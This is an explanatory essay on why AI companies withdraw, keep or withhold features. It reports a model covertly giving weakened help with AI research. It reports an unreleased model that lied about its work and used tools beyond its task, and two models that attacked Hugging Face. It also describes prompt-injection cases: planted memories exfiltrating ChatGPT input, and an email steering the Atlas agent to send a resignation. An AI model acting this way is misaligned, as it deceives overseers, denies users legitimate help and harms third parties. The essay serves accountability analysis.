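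Google Earth's image generator lasted an even shorter time. Google announced on July 30 that users could generate imaginary landscapes from real places, and rolled the tool back the next day. Henk van Ess, an expert in online research, had used it to add a fake nuclear reactor to a satellite image (Combs, 2026, *Google 'rolls back' controversial Google Earth AI feature*). Experts warned that such images would make fact-checking harder (The Straits Times, 2026, *‘Irresponsible’: Google rolls back new satellite image AI tool after backlash*). Google replied that the images carried a watermark and weren't visible to others in the main version of Earth.

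These two cases are weak evidence that some harms appear only in use. Testers could have found both problems before launch. A critic could have objected to Meta's default setting after reading one paragraph about it, and a single researcher exposed the problem with Google's tool almost at once. Bing chat is a better example, because its strangest replies came in conversations longer than Microsoft had expected people to have.

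Anthropic brought back Fable 5's limits on AI research in a changed form. When it released the model on June 9, 2026, its 319-page system card disclosed that the model would give deliberately weakened help with some cutting-edge AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models. Users saw a notice when Anthropic's software passed a cybersecurity or biology request to a weaker model, but they would see no notice when the model limited its help with AI development. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic and argued that they would avoid helping the developers most willing to break its rules.

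Researchers were furious. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to his tools in secret, and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage". Within about a day Anthropic apologised and said it would make the limits visible, but it kept them in place. Making them visible answered the complaint about secrecy, but not the objection from Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI that Anthropic would still use its best model for AI research while hindering everyone else.

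The critics knew about the limits only because Anthropic had described them. Users can't complain about a weakened answer that looks like an ordinary mediocre one, and with only 3 in 10,000 requests affected, nobody would have spotted the pattern. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing the limits, but the case also suggests that a less open company could weaken answers in this way without ever having to reverse the change.

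OpenAI rolled back ChatGPT's model router because of cost and user preference. The router, introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025, sent each question either to a fast model or to a slower "reasoning" model, which works through a problem before answering. Sam Altman said that the daily share of free users who got a reasoning model rose from under 1% to 7%. The reasoning model's answers cost more to produce and took longer. In December OpenAI removed automatic routing for free users and subscribers to Go, its cheapest paid plan, and gave them the fast model unless they chose otherwise. *Wired* reported that the router had also hurt daily use, because people didn't like to wait.

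OpenAI removed the router for the great majority of its users after 126 days, although nobody had shown that it was harmful and it probably improved many answers. So a company can withdraw features of a popular product after people are used to them when doing so saves money or brings people back, but withdrawing a feature for safety usually does neither. Companies should also check what a feature does before removing it to save money. In September, before it removed the router, OpenAI had begun sending some conversations with distressed users to its reasoning models.

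### Features that stayed

Companies have also kept features with well-known faults, and their reasons deserve as much attention as the withdrawals. ChatGPT's memory is one example. In 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger found that a malicious web page or document could make ChatGPT save false memories about a user. OpenAI closed his first report, treating the problem as a model safety issue rather than a security issue. Rehberger then built a demonstration in which a planted memory made the ChatGPT app for Mac send everything the user typed to an attacker, in that conversation and in later ones.

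In September 2024 OpenAI blocked the route by which the data left the app. This was a sensible way to contain the leak, but OpenAI didn't withdraw the memory feature, and outside content could still plant false entries in it. Faults that persist from one conversation to the next are specific to memory. Under a criterion such as "no instruction from a stranger may be stored as a fact about the user", OpenAI would have had to turn the feature off until it could stop outside content from planting entries.

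Google kept AI Overviews, the AI answers at the top of its search results, after some of them included advice in May 2024 to put glue on pizza and eat a small rock every day. Google said that many of the odd answers came from unusual searches and that some of the screenshots were fake. It made more than a dozen changes, including tighter limits on satire and on advice from forums. It also said that Overviews broke its content policies in fewer than 1 in 7 million unique searches, a measure it chose after the scandal. An answer can be wrong without breaking a content policy, so this figure is weak evidence of accuracy.

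OpenAI gave a franker reason for keeping the agent in Atlas, its web browser. In December 2025 it described an attack its own automated tester had found. An attacker hides instructions in an email, and the user later asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply. The agent reads the email and sends the user's boss a resignation letter. OpenAI trained a new version of the model to resist such attacks, known as prompt injection, and kept the agent available. It wrote that prompt injection, like scams, would probably never be fully solved, and that it aimed to find new attacks before criminals did.

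This is a reasonable position, since email has fraud too and few people want to abolish it. But if a fault will never be fully fixed, the company has to decide how much of it is too much. OpenAI published no rate of successful attacks at which it would withdraw the agent. Without one, it can keep patching each new attack and never decide whether to withdraw the agent.

xAI tried half-measures first. After Grok's image editor produced thousands of sexualised pictures of women, and some of children, X limited image generation on its site to paying subscribers on January 9, 2026. The British prime minister's office objected that this turned an unlawful service into a premium one. Only about five days later, with regulators in several countries investigating, did X announce a block on edits that put real people in revealing clothes. Restricting who can use a feature is useless if the harm falls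 on people who never used it.

The most awkward case is GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI deactivated the other model, which it had not released. Sol was still the company's leading public model on September 1, according to Forlini (2026), *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features*. OpenAI learned of the attack a week after it happened. In response, it paused some training, added monitoring of its agents, and isolated its test environments more thoroughly.

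OpenAI can reasonably argue that the fault was in its testing, since the public used Sol with safeguards and for other tasks. Still, OpenAI kept the model that had customers and withdrew the one that didn't, as we would expect from lock-in. One pair of models can't establish lock-in, though, and OpenAI may have had technical reasons to think the withdrawn model was more dangerous.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and other releases withheld

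On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Users had never had access to the model, so this case belongs with the tests before launch, although some reports called it a withdrawal.

Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026) reports that OpenAI had planned to release the model in October and could have announced it the next day at its annual developer conference. People expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without help. In internal tests, however, it didn't follow instructions closely enough, was dishonest about its work, and used outside tools and services beyond its task without asking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told reporters that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026)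 adds that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorised behaviour.

OpenAI let concerns about behaviour stop this launch, even though that meant giving up a more capable model on the eve of its biggest event of the year. It had not done so with the GPT-4o update of April 2025. But OpenAI has never published the standard the model had to meet, so outsiders can't tell how far it fell short. If a later model passes, they won't know whether the model improved or OpenAI changed the standard.

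The decision may also have become public by accident. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, notes that OpenAI confirmed it after *The Wall Street Journal* had reported it that day. Without that report, the company might still have announced the decision, but if it hadn't, the public would not have known about an encouraging safety decision.

When GPT-6 Astra reached a written threshold, the Critical level for cyber capability, OpenAI strengthened its protections and released the model on September 3. Yet GPT-6.1 Astra, which fell short of an unwritten standard, never launched. The contrast is odd, but the decisions are compatible because the written rule calls for safeguards and doesn't forbid release. They suggest that, at OpenAI in 2026, the safety staff's judgement mattered at least as much as the published thresholds, an arrangement that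 works only as long as the company has staff whose judgement it respects.

Microsoft's Recall comes closest to being a withdrawn memory feature, but it too was stopped before launch. Recall takes regular screenshots of a PC so that the user can search them later. Microsoft announced it in May 2024 for release on June 18. Researchers soon found that an early version kept its record in a database that other software could easily read, and on June 13 Microsoft pulled Recall from the launch. Microsoft released it to the public in April 2025 with encryption. It was off by default, and opening the record required a face, fingerprint or PIN check. The feature was clearly better after the ten-month delay, and no user's screenshots leaked in the meantime.

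A company can't withdraw a model's weights once people have downloaded them, so its only option is to withhold them. When Altman delayed OpenAI's open model in July 2025, he explained that "once weights are out, they can’t be pulled back" (The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety*). OpenAI released the model the following month.

### Cancelled public systems and incident databases

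Researchers have studied AI withdrawals more carefully in government than in business. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) examined 61 automated systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled. These included systems for detecting benefit fraud, predicting crime and flagging children at risk. The most common reason, in about half the cases, was that the agency itself doubted whether the system worked. Protests, critical journalism and lawsuits were also common reasons, and many cancellations had several causes.

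Companies rarely give that reason. Of the 20 cases in the table, only the text detector was withdrawn because a finished product did its job badly. The difference may come from who pays. An agency that buys a fraud detection system has a budget and an auditor, and it can compare the number of frauds found with the cost of the system. A company that adds memory to an assistant has no equivalent test unless it sets one up, and it spends little by keeping a feature that isn't very useful.

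Public bodies are also easier to sue. In February 2020 a Dutch court stopped SyRI, a government system that combined people's records to find likely benefit fraudsters, because it violated the right to private life. The case took about two years, and the law behind the system dated from 2014. Courts can therefore end a system against its owner's wishes, but far too slowly to help with a feature trial.

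Redden and colleagues studied only systems that ended, so their work can't show what share of public systems fail. Databases of AI incidents start from harms instead, so they should make it possible to measure how often companies respond. In *Who Is Responsible When AI Fails?*, Hadan and colleagues (2025) analysed 202 incidents involving privacy and ethics. They found that developers disclosed few incidents themselves and rarely took corrective measures. But incident databases rely heavily on news reports, and journalists who cover a scandal often miss a later repair, so companies may have made corrections that the databases don't record.

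The databases can also make a company's response look stronger than it was. The OECD entry *OpenAI Pauses Astra AI Model Over Autonomous Cyberattack Risks* (2026) records that OpenAI paused development of Astra until it had stricter controls, but OpenAI paused only part of the work. An AI system wrote the summary from press coverage, and the site warns readers not to treat it as the OECD's official view. Someone counting company responses from such entries would wrongly record a complete halt.

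### Why nobody knows the withdrawal rate

The 20 cases can't show how often companies withdraw bad features, because nobody has counted how many features the companies released. If the companies in the table released 400 AI features over the same years, they withdrew at least 5% of them, but if they released 4,000, they withdrew at least 0.5%. Whether either rate is too low or too high depends on how many of the features were harmful.

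Unannounced rollbacks make any count of withdrawals less accurate. In August 2025 a faulty update to the software that runs Claude Opus 4.1 degraded some answers for 56.5 hours before Anthropic reversed it. Willison (2025), in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, thought the incident notable because users often complain that a model has got worse and are usually wrong. Anthropic confirmed this one on its status page. If it hadn't, the complaints would have looked like the mistaken ones. According to Goldman, users had similar suspicions in 2026, when Anthropic changed its coding tool, Claude Code, without announcing the change.

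Press coverage also favours cases that are funny, frightening or easy to illustrate, such as those involving Black Nazis and fake reactors. A translation feature that a company drops because it translates Swahili badly may get no coverage, even if it did more harm. The table certainly overrepresents cases from American companies writing in English. It includes no cases from Chinese companies, though they run some of the world's most popular assistants.

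Accounts of even basic facts can be unreliable. Stan (2026), in *Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later*, wrote that the Instagram tool lasted a week, but by Meta's own dates it lasted three days. Companies also describe their motives in flattering terms. Schenck (2026), in *Google Earth slams the brakes on Gemini image generation*, pointed out that Google has never specified which policies its Earth users broke or what the new safeguards would have to block.

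A public register would make it easier to check whether companies withdraw features. Each company could list every AI feature it launches, with the launch date, the number of users to the nearest power of ten, and, if the feature ends, the date and reason. This would take an employee a few hours a month. Researchers could then compare features that had withdrawal criteria with those that didn't, to find out whether the criteria do any good.

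### Questions for judging a probationary release

Until such a register exists, outsiders have to judge each release separately. Suppose a company announces that a new shopping agent is "on probation". An outsider can ask these questions without inside information, and a refusal to answer is also informative.

1. Is there a dated copy of the terms from before launch? A company can edit its own web page, so a copy in an independent archive is better.
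2. Would two strangers with the same data agree on whether the agent had met a withdrawal criterion? Forlini quotes OpenAI's condition for widening access to Astra's cyber abilities, confidence that the model had "the right calibration", which fails this test.
3. Does the company publish the number of sessions as well as the number of incidents? Without the session count, nobody can apply the rule of three to a trial with no incidents.
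4. Could the fault be invisible to whoever is counting? Users can't report a weakened answer or a leak to a stranger. Someone has to look for those in the records, and the company should explain who does.
5. Who can order the withdrawal, and has that person ever ordered one, at least as a drill? If the company gives only a department's name, assume that nobody in it feels responsible.
6. What happens on the day after the trial if everyone is on holiday? The answer should be one sentence long.
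7. Have the terms changed since launch? Compare the current page with the old copy. Stricter terms are fine, but looser ones mean that the company has abandoned the probation.
8. If the company "paused" the agent, what has to be true before it comes back, and who checks? A promise of stronger guardrails doesn't answer this.
9. What happens to the people already affected? For a shopping agent, the company should explain who pays for the wrong purchases and how to cancel the scheduled ones.
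10. Did the company publish its decision at the end, with the results, even though it decided to keep the agent? Companies announce withdrawals because users notice them. They have much less reason to explain why something stayed.

If the company has no dated terms, or can't explain what happens when nobody decides, the agent isn't on probation, even if the announcement says it is. A poor answer to one of the other questions is less serious. For example, a start-up with 12 employees may have no outside reviewer but could still run an honest trial by publishing its incident records for others to check.
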